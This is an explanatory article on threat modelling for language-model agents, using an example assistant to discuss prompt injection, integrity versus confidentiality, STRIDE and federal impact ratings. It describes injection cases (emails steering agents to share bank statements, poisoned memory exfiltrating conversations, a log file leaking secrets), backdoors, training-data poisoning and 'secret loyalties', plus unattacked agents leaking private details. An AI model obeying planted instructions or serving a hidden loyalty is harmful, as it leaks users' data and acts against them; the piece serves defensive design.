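# Threat modelling for language model agents: security objectives and STRIDE

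## Language model agents, security objectives and STRIDE

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, and often to a memory, that takes actions to reach a user's goal. Threat modelling means working out what can go wrong with a system, preferably while it is still being designed, and deciding what to do about it. Security engineers who model threats to agents have to decide whether to first protect the integrity of the agent's actions or the confidentiality of the data it can reach. They also have to decide whether STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft adopted in 1999 for products like Windows NT and Office, is still a useful way to classify threats to a system built around a language model.

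An assistant might read its user's email, fetch web pages, keep a memory, edit a calendar and send messages. Suppose its user, Ana, asks it to find yesterday's workshop invitation, put the workshop in the calendar and tell the organiser she is coming. An ordinary program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, some notes from memory and Ana's request, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, so the program runs the search and adds the email to the prompt. The email gives a link instead of a time, so the model outputs a request for the web page, and the program adds the page's text to the prompt. Finally, the model outputs requests to create a calendar entry, message the organiser and save a memory note that Ana will be away that Thursday, and the program carries them out.

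Ana wrote only one sentence of this text. The email came from its sender, and the page from anyone who can put words on that site. Anthropic points out that for an agent that browses, every page, embedded document, advertisement and script is a possible route for an attack. The calendar is a less obvious route, since strangers can send invitations that appear in it. The memory is the easiest to overlook. The assistant wrote the note about Thursday in its own words, but the content came from the email and the page. Next month the note will enter the prompt for another task with nothing to show where that content came from.

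### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In Ana's case, it might be a few lines in the invitation addressed to the assistant instead of to her. In an example from OpenAI, an email gets an agent with inbox access to find the user's bank statements and share them with the sender. Simple attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion con artists use on people. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI test in which an automated attacker planted an email in an inbox, and the browser agent followed its hidden instructions while scanning the inbox for a routine task.

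Prompt injection attacks have been found outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate human readers and AI assistants at the same time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on prompt injection, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

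The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so developers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never reads a value as a command. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whether they came from Ana's sentence or the organiser's email. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused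 deputy, but he doubts that they can fully repair a language model.

Developers put markers around each part of a prompt to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and training teaches the model to rank these sources. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activations to find out why. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a small classifier to tell from the activations alone which marker surrounded the text. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the markers' effects on the activations.

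They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the average was 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user markers, which should have turned all of it into user text, the average was again 85%, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label. That case study covers one conversation and one open-weight model, but Ye and colleagues also found the pattern in other models, and it correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

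There is also a theoretical result. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts:

- The shared representation does not allow a reliable reconstruction of where a piece of text came from.
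- Untrusted text enters the same computation that decides what the model does next.
- A finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour over the endless ways of phrasing the same request.

The theorem depends on the architecture, so it would not apply to a model with a separate channel for instructions. It also does not cover how often attacks succeed, which may now be rare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate on a test by the security firm Gray Swan was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did as well or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

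Those are large improvements, but a success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to hijack it. He accepted that training had made attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component whose every action the surrounding system must check. On either view, the person modelling threats to Ana's assistant should assume that some email will eventually steer it, and ask what the assistant could then do.

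### Security objectives and the meanings of integrity

A security objective is a property that a system should keep under attack. The traditional three are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security specialists, gives working definitions. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can get at the data. Integrity means that only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that the system is ready when someone needs it and performs acceptably. Confidentiality has failed if Ana's bank statements reach a stranger, and availability has failed if the assistant hangs on the morning of the workshop.

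Integrity is harder to pin down for an agent, because people use the word for at least three different properties.

*Data integrity*, the traditional kind, means that data is accurate and nobody has changed it without authorisation. For the assistant, it covers the mailbox, the calendar and the memory.

*Action integrity* means that the agent does only what its authorised user and policy allow, whatever else it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses a similar objective. Its policy limits actions and information flows, and only a user, administrator or developer can set the policy, so a web page cannot widen it. A forbidden action counts as a violation whether the model was hijacked or made a mistake, but not if the system blocks the action before it happens. An agent can therefore keep its action integrity even when an injection hijacks its model.

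*Model integrity* means that nobody has secretly altered the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its training data. A backdoor in the weights, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, breaks this property before Ana types anything. The position paper treats the model as untrusted, so it neither assumes such backdoors nor rules them out.

These properties can fail separately. Suppose the workshop email persuades the assistant to forward Ana's tax documents. The documents and the model's weights are unchanged, but action integrity and confidentiality have both failed. An unwanted calendar change is harder to judge. The assistant has permission to write to the calendar, so the change passes a check on who is writing, and whether it was "appropriate" depends on what Ana asked for.

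One security failure can also lead to another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack in which an untrusted page or document planted instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac application, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The stored memory lost its integrity first, then the application's actions did, and finally the conversations lost their confidentiality, which the user could not see.

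Authors who rank integrity first often mean different properties by it, which affects what the ranking implies. Ranking data integrity first puts the accuracy of records above their secrecy. Action integrity already includes much of confidentiality, because the policy forbids actions such as sending a private file to a stranger.

### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Naming the objectives does not reveal how a design might fail them. As Hernan and colleagues put it, "there is no integrity or availability API", meaning no ready-made function that a programmer can call to obtain either. Threat modelling approaches the matter from the side of failure. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines it as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Most current versions follow four questions, whose wording Adam Shostack, formerly of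 Microsoft, and others worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of the four questions. "Working on" keeps attention on the part under development, where changes are easy to make, whereas "building" would encourage people to review everything that already exists. He prefers "what can go wrong" to asking about threats because people otherwise argue over what a threat is. "Do about it" allows answers other than a fix. A team may redesign a feature, pass the risk to someone else or accept it. The developers of Ana's assistant, for example, might decide that it will never send attachments, which removes that capability and the danger that comes with it. The last question covers whether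 the work was effective and worth the time. The Manifesto requires only a "good enough" job, and Shostack worries that this draws attention away from the long view.

STRIDE helps answer the second question. It comes from *The threats to our products*, a memo dated 1 April 1999 in which Kohnfelder and Garg asked every Microsoft product team to go through six categories of threat during design. The memo appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack credits it as the first work to structure the process of finding threats, at a time when experts mostly thought hard and published their conclusions.

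Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise, that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes a threat possible, and an attack is an action a malicious intruder takes to exploit a vulnerability. For the assistant, the leak of a bank statement is a threat, the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is a vulnerability, and sending the doctored invitation is an attack.

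The table lists the memo's six categories, each with an example from the memo. The violated properties come from Hernan and colleagues, who matched them to the categories seven years later.

| Category in the memo | Property it violates | Meaning | Example from the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of user identity | Authentication | Posing as a valid user or resource to get access | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects the passwords that users type |
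| Tampering with data | Integrity | Changing system or user data without authorisation | An intruder alters data in transit on a network that does not check for changes |
| Repudiability | Non-repudiation | Doing something illegitimate that nobody can trace | A user denies sending a message, and no signature proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people who should not see it | A server returns data without checking the requester's right to it |
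| Denial of service | Availability | Making the system temporarily unavailable or unusable | One process takes up all the processor's time |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An unprivileged user gains privileged access | Oversized input overruns its space in memory, and the user's code runs with system privileges |

Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes STRIDE as a finer-grained version of confidentiality, integrity and availability, seen from the attacker's side. Three of the categories each negate one of those objectives. The others concern who someone is, what they may do and whether anyone can prove afterwards what they did. "Integrity" here mostly means data integrity. A 2007 chart by Shostack defines tampering as modifying data or code, and no single STRIDE category covers an agent that does something its user never asked for. The memo comes closest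 in two passing remarks. It lists "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" under tampering, and running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process under elevation of privilege.

The STRIDE categories overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg, who invented them, note that elevation of privilege can enable tampering and that spoofing can hide who performed an action. Hernan and colleagues discuss an attacker who deletes a salesperson's computer from a list so that the computer can no longer register sales. They classify this as tampering, concede that it could also be called denial of service, and advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology".

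### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE per element

STRIDE's six categories are usually applied to a data flow diagram, which reduces a system to four kinds of element. External entities, which Hernan and colleagues call interactors, are the people and systems outside the designers' control. Processes are running code, data stores are data at rest, and data flows are the arrows that show information moving between the other elements. Microsoft's method adds trust boundaries, dotted lines that Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, defines as places where the two sides operate at different levels of privilege. Shostack says the method uses data flow diagrams because they are easy to understand and because a great many attacks on software involve data flowing through it.

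Hernan and colleagues warn against data flow diagrams in which data appears from nowhere or goes into a store that nobody reads. They also rule out what they call psychokinesis, an arrow that runs straight from a person to a disk with no process in between. Designers can merge similar elements inside the same trust boundary into one. Anything across a boundary is best drawn as a plain external entity, since an attacker there need not use the designers' software or follow their protocols.

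At first, Microsoft's teams used STRIDE with these diagrams by sitting in a meeting and asking what the spoofing threat to each component was, then the tampering threat, and so on. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a 2007 post by the engineer Larry Osterman, recalls that this was haphazard and missed the point. The improvement came from noticing that some categories make sense only for some elements. A data store runs at no privilege level, so there is nothing in it to elevate. A human being outside the system can be the victim of an impersonator and can deny having done something, but the designers cannot sensibly list denial of service against her. The resulting chart, known as STRIDE per element, looks like this:

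| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | No | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data flow | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Hernan and colleagues left repudiation out for data stores. Osterman later added it for logs because an intruder may flood or damage a log to hide what happened. Using the chart, an analyst goes through the diagram element by element and considers each category marked for that element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* notes that a team may not care about all the threats this produces, but the element is still exposed to them.

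The chart rests on experience more than theory. Shostack traces it to an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by two Microsoft colleagues and makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it. It reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. Hernan and colleagues add that nobody can yet show that components which are individually safe from a threat remain safe in combination. Threats frequently appear only when someone joins systems together, and an agent joins a mailbox, a calendar and the open web.

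The diagram of Ana's assistant is small. The external entities are Ana, the people she corresponds with, the websites and an administrator. There are four processes: the control program that assembles prompts and carries out requests, the language model, a mail service, and the tools, which can share one circle because they sit inside the same boundary. The data stores are the mailbox, the calendar, the memory and an activity log. The psychokinesis rule requires the mail service, because correspondents cannot write to the mailbox directly. The administrator is included because somebody has to read the log.

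The main flows are these:

- Ana's requests go to the control program, and its answers come back to her.
- Correspondents' messages go through the mail service into the mailbox.
- The control program sends the assembled prompt to the model, and the model returns either a reply or a request for an action.
- The control program passes requests to the tools, which read the mailbox, read and change the calendar, fetch pages from websites and send messages to correspondents. The results flow back.
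- The control program reads and writes the memory and writes to the log, which the administrator reads.

One trust boundary separates the external entities from everything else. If the designers follow *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a second one surrounds the model, so every request for an action crosses this boundary before reaching the control program, where a check can stop it.

The drawing fits the agent poorly in two places. The first is the mailbox and the memory, which lie inside the outer boundary but hold text that strangers wrote or influenced. The dotted lines show where data is and what privileges apply there, but not who wrote it. An analyst who wants to record the author has to add that separately, for instance with the security labels that some formal models attach to data. The second is the arrow from the control program to the model. Ana's sentence, the invitation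 and the web page reach the control program by separate routes but leave it in a single prompt, so the analyst can't draw a dotted line between them inside the circle that stands for the model.

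## Expert arguments about protecting actions or data first

Security specialists were arguing about secrecy and integrity long before language models existed. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper comparing military and commercial security policies. They argued that research on data security had followed the needs of the armed forces, which mainly fear disclosure. Companies have secrets too, but they mainly fear unauthorised changes, such as a false invoice or an altered balance. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, gave businesses no adequate policy for preventing such changes.

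### Clark and Wilson's controls

Clark and Wilson based their policy on two controls that offices already used. A *well-formed transaction* changes data only through an approved procedure that leaves the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment appears in two accounts, and the program must record both entries or neither. *Separation of duty* divides a task among several people so that no one can complete a fraud alone. In a purchasing department, one employee requests the goods, another issues the order, a third confirms the delivery and a fourth authorises payment.

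Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, published a summary that turns these controls into nine rules. The computer enforces four of them:

- Users change trusted data only through approved programs, never directly.
- Users run only the operations that someone has explicitly authorised for them.
- The system authenticates every user.
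- Only a security officer can change the authorisations.

The other five need people to certify that the system meets them:

- Trusted data agrees with the real world.
- Approved programs keep valid data valid.
- The system separates duties.
- A log that nobody can tamper with records every operation.
- A program that takes in untrusted data either validates it or rejects it.

Each permission therefore ties together a user, a program and some data, whereas the Orange Book dealt only in subjects and objects.

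Clark and Wilson wanted to preserve data integrity, but they did it by restricting actions. Their rules would only partly protect Ana's assistant. The permission rules would let an injected calendar change through, as would any check on who is writing. But the hijack breaks the last certification rule, because the assistant has taken in an untrusted email without validating or rejecting it. An auditor in 1987 could plausibly certify how a bookkeeping program handled its inputs, but nobody can certify how a language model will handle every email it might read.

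In October 1987, 38 researchers, system designers and security managers met to test the model. They judged it a "useful first approximation", but not fully consistent or complete. Many thought the hardest problem was whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. Agents raise the same problem, because reading a private file and sending an email may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the file's contents.

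The workshop also eased the dispute between the two camps. Earl Boebert of Honeywell showed how LOCK, a secure computer then in development, could implement Clark and Wilson's rules on top of a core that enforced confidentiality. Most participants came to see the two policies as compatible, with the Orange Book protecting the operating system and Clark and Wilson's rules protecting the application running on it.

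### Schneier's case for integrity

Bruce Schneier, a security writer who lectures at Harvard and the University of Toronto, makes the most explicit case for ranking integrity first in AI. In *Integrity in a World of AI*, Schneier (2026) calls it the most elusive of the three traditional security properties and the most important in a world of AI-powered devices. He has given his reasons in several essays and talks since 2025, using "integrity" in different senses across them.

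One argument for protecting actions first is based on what attackers want. Schneier (2025) says in *AI and Trust* that an adversary would most like to manipulate an AI system's output, would settle for eavesdropping on it, and failing that would disrupt it. In his example, nobody will trust an AI adviser in a trade negotiation, however accurate, without some assurance that a foreign government hasn't hacked it. Integrity here means that the output is free of outside manipulation. This is close to action integrity, although an attacker might manipulate the output by altering the model itself. Schneier offers no data for the order of preference, and it must vary with the attacker. For example, a thief after Ana's bank statements wants to eavesdrop, and manipulates the assistant only to do that.

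He also argues that most attacks on AI systems are already integrity attacks. Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* lists stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars, prompt injection, and manipulation of a model's training data, and calls integrity the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system. It uses "integrity" in a much broader sense, which covers the correctness of data from collection to deletion and includes honest mistakes. Counting attacks under such a wide definition shows how attackers get in but not what they take. An injection that gets Ana's tax documents forwarded to a stranger would count as an integrity attack, even though she has lost the documents' secrecy.

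The third argument is historical. In Schneier's account, the early web was about making information available, and today's web, with its banking and social media, is about keeping it confidential. He expects the coming web of connected devices and AI agents to depend on integrity, meaning both data integrity and correct processing, which machines must be able to verify. Cars, for instance, cannot coordinate without reliable messages from one another. Schneier presents this last stage as a forecast. It gives a reason to expect more integrity problems, but an assistant that reads private mail still has all the old confidentiality problems.

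The argument most relevant to agents comes from his March 2026 talk at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) quotes him: "When computers have write access to the world, correctness is paramount." This concerns action integrity, because the danger comes from what the system does, such as braking at the wrong distance. In the same talk, he said that no company should let an AI system without integrity near its sensitive data. That makes integrity a precondition for confidentiality, which is a stronger claim than that integrity matters more.

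Schneier's definition of integrity includes some of what is usually called confidentiality. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security) divides integrity into four kinds: input, processing, storage and contextual. *Contextual integrity* means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. A smart speaker that builds advertising profiles from family conversations violates it, even if the profiles are accurate. The essay also lists a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations as a failure of storage integrity. Most engineers would call that a confidentiality breach. If integrity includes such breaches, it ranks above confidentiality partly because of how it is defined.

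Schneier's remedies at the conference included checking where data comes from, giving systems as few permissions as possible, and strictly separating content from commands. In an October 2025 essay, collected in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "integrity"*, he and Barath Raghavan doubt that current models allow this separation, writing that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". If they are right, designers who put integrity first have to enforce it outside the model, which in practice means checking the model's actions.

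### Google's two risks and Microsoft's assets

The companies that build agents have been less willing to rank protecting actions against protecting data. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name two primary concerns: rogue actions (unintended, harmful or policy-violating things an agent does) and sensitive data disclosure (the unauthorised revelation of private information). They put neither first, although they aim their layered defences particularly at rogue actions that stem from prompt injection.

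Rogue actions and data disclosure overlap, because the first describes what an agent does and the second what somebody loses. In Díaz and colleagues' first example of a rogue action, a malicious email manipulates an agent into leaking user data. In another, which involves no attacker, an agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong Mike and shares sensitive information with him. Díaz and colleagues classify both as rogue actions, though the harm in each is a disclosure. They say that the potential damage from a rogue action grows with the agent's permissions and tools. They call the damage from disclosure "often irreversible", which they do not say about rogue actions in general.

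Shostack reviewed the paper a month later in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He reads it as a high-level threat model, though Google doesn't label it as one. It describes an architecture and what can go wrong in it, and proposes defences, so a team building its own agent can use it as a template and add more specific threats. He wishes it were clearer about which defences are Google's job and which are the customer's.

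His other complaint matters more for action integrity. Google says an agent's actions should reasonably match the user's intent, and calls this alignment. Shostack asks whose intent counts if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to sell him a ticket. He, Expedia and Google may each want something different from the purchase, and Google's AI laboratory has elsewhere defined alignment by the developer's intent or by society's goals. Anyone protecting an agent's actions has to settle this first, because nobody can say which actions are unauthorised until someone has decided who may give the agent orders. Secrecy raises a similar question about who may see what, but organisations have decades of practice at answering it.

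Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, advises teams to start threat modelling from what they want to protect. Its list of common assets has five entries:

- the safety of users
- their trust in the system
- the privacy and security of sensitive data
- the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data
- the integrity of agent actions and their downstream effects

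The list is unranked, but Microsoft's rule for setting priorities is to order threats by impact and use likelihood only to decide the form of the response. Microsoft argues that the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood fails at large scale, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world. This rule gives no general reason to protect actions before data. An agent that can read medical records but only draft replies would need a different order of priorities from one that can move money but sees nothing private.

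### The neglect of model integrity

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also want more attention for integrity, but they mean model integrity, which for them includes the infrastructure that trains and runs the model. They argue that integrity has been neglected. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to keep their systems available, since outages lose them revenue and customers. Confidentiality has at least a starting point in a report by the research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of model weights. Nobody has written an equivalent for integrity that sets out the threats, defines levels of security and recommends defences.

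Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest subversion they describe is a political slant, which ordinary evaluations would probably catch. Backdoors are worse, and a "secret loyalty", where the model serves the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger, is the worst. They think backdoors are feasible now and secret loyalties could become feasible in the near future. As evidence that poisoning takes little effort, they cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

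This doesn't show that integrity matters more than confidentiality, because a neglected problem may deserve the next hour of research even if it is the smaller one. Banerjee and Aarne write about national security and address the US government, which can fund research and organise tests of a developer's defences. The designers of Ana's assistant can do much less about a backdoor in a model they bought. They can limit what a subverted model can do, which again requires controls on actions.

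### Whether protecting actions also protects data

The best practical reason to protect actions first is that stealing data usually requires one. Díaz and colleagues write that attackers often get at sensitive data by exploiting an agent's actions, typically through prompt injection. Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, describes the same kind of theft. If the system around Ana's assistant blocks the sending, a hijacked model can read her tax return but not pass it on. Checks on actions can also stop an injected purchase or deletion, which confidentiality controls would do little to prevent because no secret is at stake.

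Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, develop this into a full definition of security for agents. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent all the way to the final operation. They break this down into four properties:

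- *Instruction integrity* means that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- *Data flow integrity* means that sensitive data doesn't travel through a tool request to an unauthorised destination.
- *Judgment integrity* means that irrelevant text doesn't sway the agent's decisions.
- *Tool integrity* means that each tool does only what it advertises.

Qu and colleagues count data theft as an integrity violation, but their scheme only partly supports the integrity-first side. It needs the second property because the first doesn't stop every leak, and data can escape "even when every tool call aligns to the user's intent". In one example, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and an instruction planted in a log file gets secret settings into the report. The user did ask for an email to that teammate, so it passes a check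 on the action and its recipient. To catch the leak, someone has to have marked the settings as secret, and the mark has to follow them into the report. Engineers who protect actions this thoroughly are also protecting confidentiality.

Judgment integrity covers a failure that checks on actions and on data would both miss. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let *δ* be added text that doesn't change the right answer. Qu and colleagues require that

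*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means adding the text to the material. If an agent reviews a scientific paper and scores it higher because the paper praises itself, the agent has violated this condition without leaking anything or making an unauthorised request. The condition is hard to use in practice, because someone must already know the right answer to say which text is irrelevant. None of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues assessed covered all four properties.

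Other leaks happen without a hijack. The email to the wrong Mike violates action integrity, which covers mistakes as well as hijacks, but a defence that looks for injected instructions would let it through because there are none. Checking the recipient against the user's address book might not stop it either, since the wrong Mike may well be listed there.

A model can share inappropriate information even when it sends a message to the right recipient. Schneier on Security quotes the abstract of *CIMemories*, which tests whether models share remembered personal details only when appropriate. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave the models tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate. Leading models had violation rates of up to 69%. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, the rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40,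 and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Asking the models to be discreet didn't solve the problem, because they then tended to share everything or nothing. Newer models may do better. These leaks happened without an attack, and a rule about who may receive a message would not have caught them.

Google's paper acknowledges a related weakness in the policy engine it proposes, a program outside the model that checks each action against fixed rules before it happens. Such a rule has trouble with an agent that reads a document and then sends an email, because the sequence of actions is the same whether the user wanted a summary sent to a colleague or an attacker is stealing the document.

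The other objection to starting with actions is that people can reverse some of them. Ana can delete a false calendar entry, but she can't make a stranger forget her bank statement. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, lists undoing the damage as one way to defend a system in *Security in Distributed Systems* (2005), and notes that it "helps with integrity", with backups as an example. Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, argues that computer security should concentrate on dealing with breaches after they happen. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Retroactive Security* (2012) reports his main illustration, that the financial system is secure mainly because almost any transaction can be undone. Schneier's own examples of integrity measures include the undo button and the reboot, and neither has a counterpart for secrets.

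This objection is sound for calendars and ledgers, but many actions are permanent too. Nobody can take back a message once the recipient has read it, or restore a file that had no backup. The 1987 workshop used the same distinction to draw the boundary of an organisation's control, beyond which a further transaction can no longer reverse a loss. Google and Microsoft both recommend human approval for irreversible actions, whatever kind of harm they might do. That rule seems a better guide than ranking actions above data or data above actions. It requires approval both for sending a private file and for deleting the only copy of it, but lets the assistant move calendar entries without asking.

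### The OWASP vote and the incident record

Most of these arguments rest on the judgement of a few people. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit that ranks security risks, can draw on a much larger group. In August 2026 it published a new top ten for applications built on language models, in which "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines this as a weakness, caused by too much functionality, permission or autonomy, that lets an application do damage when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated.

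The rise suggests that practitioners worry more about actions than they did a year earlier. But sensitive information disclosure still ranked above excessive agency, in second place, and prompt injection ranked first. The entries also differ in kind, since prompt injection is a method of attack, disclosure is a harm, and excessive agency is a design flaw. A single theft of Ana's tax documents could involve all three, so her assistant's designers can't use the ranking to decide whether to protect actions or data first. OWASP also has a separate list for agents.

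Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of how OWASP made the ranking. A vote by practitioners counted for three quarters, and a record of real incidents, which OWASP used for the first time, counted for the rest. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

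The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading output that a person or system acts on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. It ended up seventh, two places higher than before. Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern and would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the record would look the same if practitioners overrated the risk.

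Expert opinion and the record agreed reasonably well on the two entries closest to actions and data, excessive agency and disclosure. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for disclosure, and Invicti makes both claims in different parts of the same article. Many of the people involved also have a commercial interest. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is an executive at a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

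Expert judgement is most useful for finding ways a system can fail before anyone has counted the failures. A specialist could see without statistics that an agent might email the wrong Mike, or that a permitted report might contain a secret. The disagreement over misinformation suggests that the same people can be badly wrong about how often a failure happens. Which objective to put first depends on how much harm each choice prevents, and a better survey would not settle that. To find out, someone would have to build comparable agents, protect actions first in some and data first in others, and measure what their users lose. Schneier, Google and Microsoft do not report such a comparison, and OWASP's ranking does not contain one.

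## How guidance turns a security objective into controls

US federal agencies rate how much harm the loss of each security objective would do to each system, so whether secrecy or integrity comes first depends on the system. They use the ratings to choose controls, the safeguards that prevent, limit or detect threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian agencies, set out the rating method in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Private organisations can use the method voluntarily.

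### Rating the harm

An agency starts by listing the types of information in a system, such as contract data or personnel files. For each type, it rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. The impact is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm, such as a death or a major financial loss. The likelihood of an attack does not affect the rating, so the method resembles Microsoft's advice to order threats by impact.

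For each objective, the system as a whole takes the highest rating of any type of information in it, which NIST calls the high water mark. If *r*ₒ(*t*) is the rating of information type *t* for objective *o*, the system's rating is

*R*ₒ = max over all *t* of *r*ₒ(*t*).

One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system holds live sensor readings and routine office records. Nobody would be harmed if the readings leaked, but false or missing readings could be disastrous. The system therefore rates high for integrity and availability, and low for confidentiality because of the office records. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, since a breach could expose how the control system works.

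Two invented agents show how the ratings can diverge. An archive agent answers investigators' questions about closed cases. It reads copies of files that name informants, and it cannot change anything. A payment agent reads a public register of approved grants and pays the recipients. A leak from the archive could get an informant killed, while damage to the copies would only be a nuisance. The payment agent sees nothing private, but false payment orders could lose a great deal of money. An agency might rate them like this:

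| Agent | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive agent | High | Low | Low |
| Payment agent | Low | High | Low |

The payment agent handles only public data, but its confidentiality rating is low rather than "not applicable". An agency may mark confidentiality "not applicable" for a type of information but never for a whole system, because every system has some internal details to protect, such as the payment agent's bank credentials. NIST requires agencies to protect such details as strongly as the most critical or sensitive user information in the system, so an agent that handles no private data may still hold a secret that needs strong protection.

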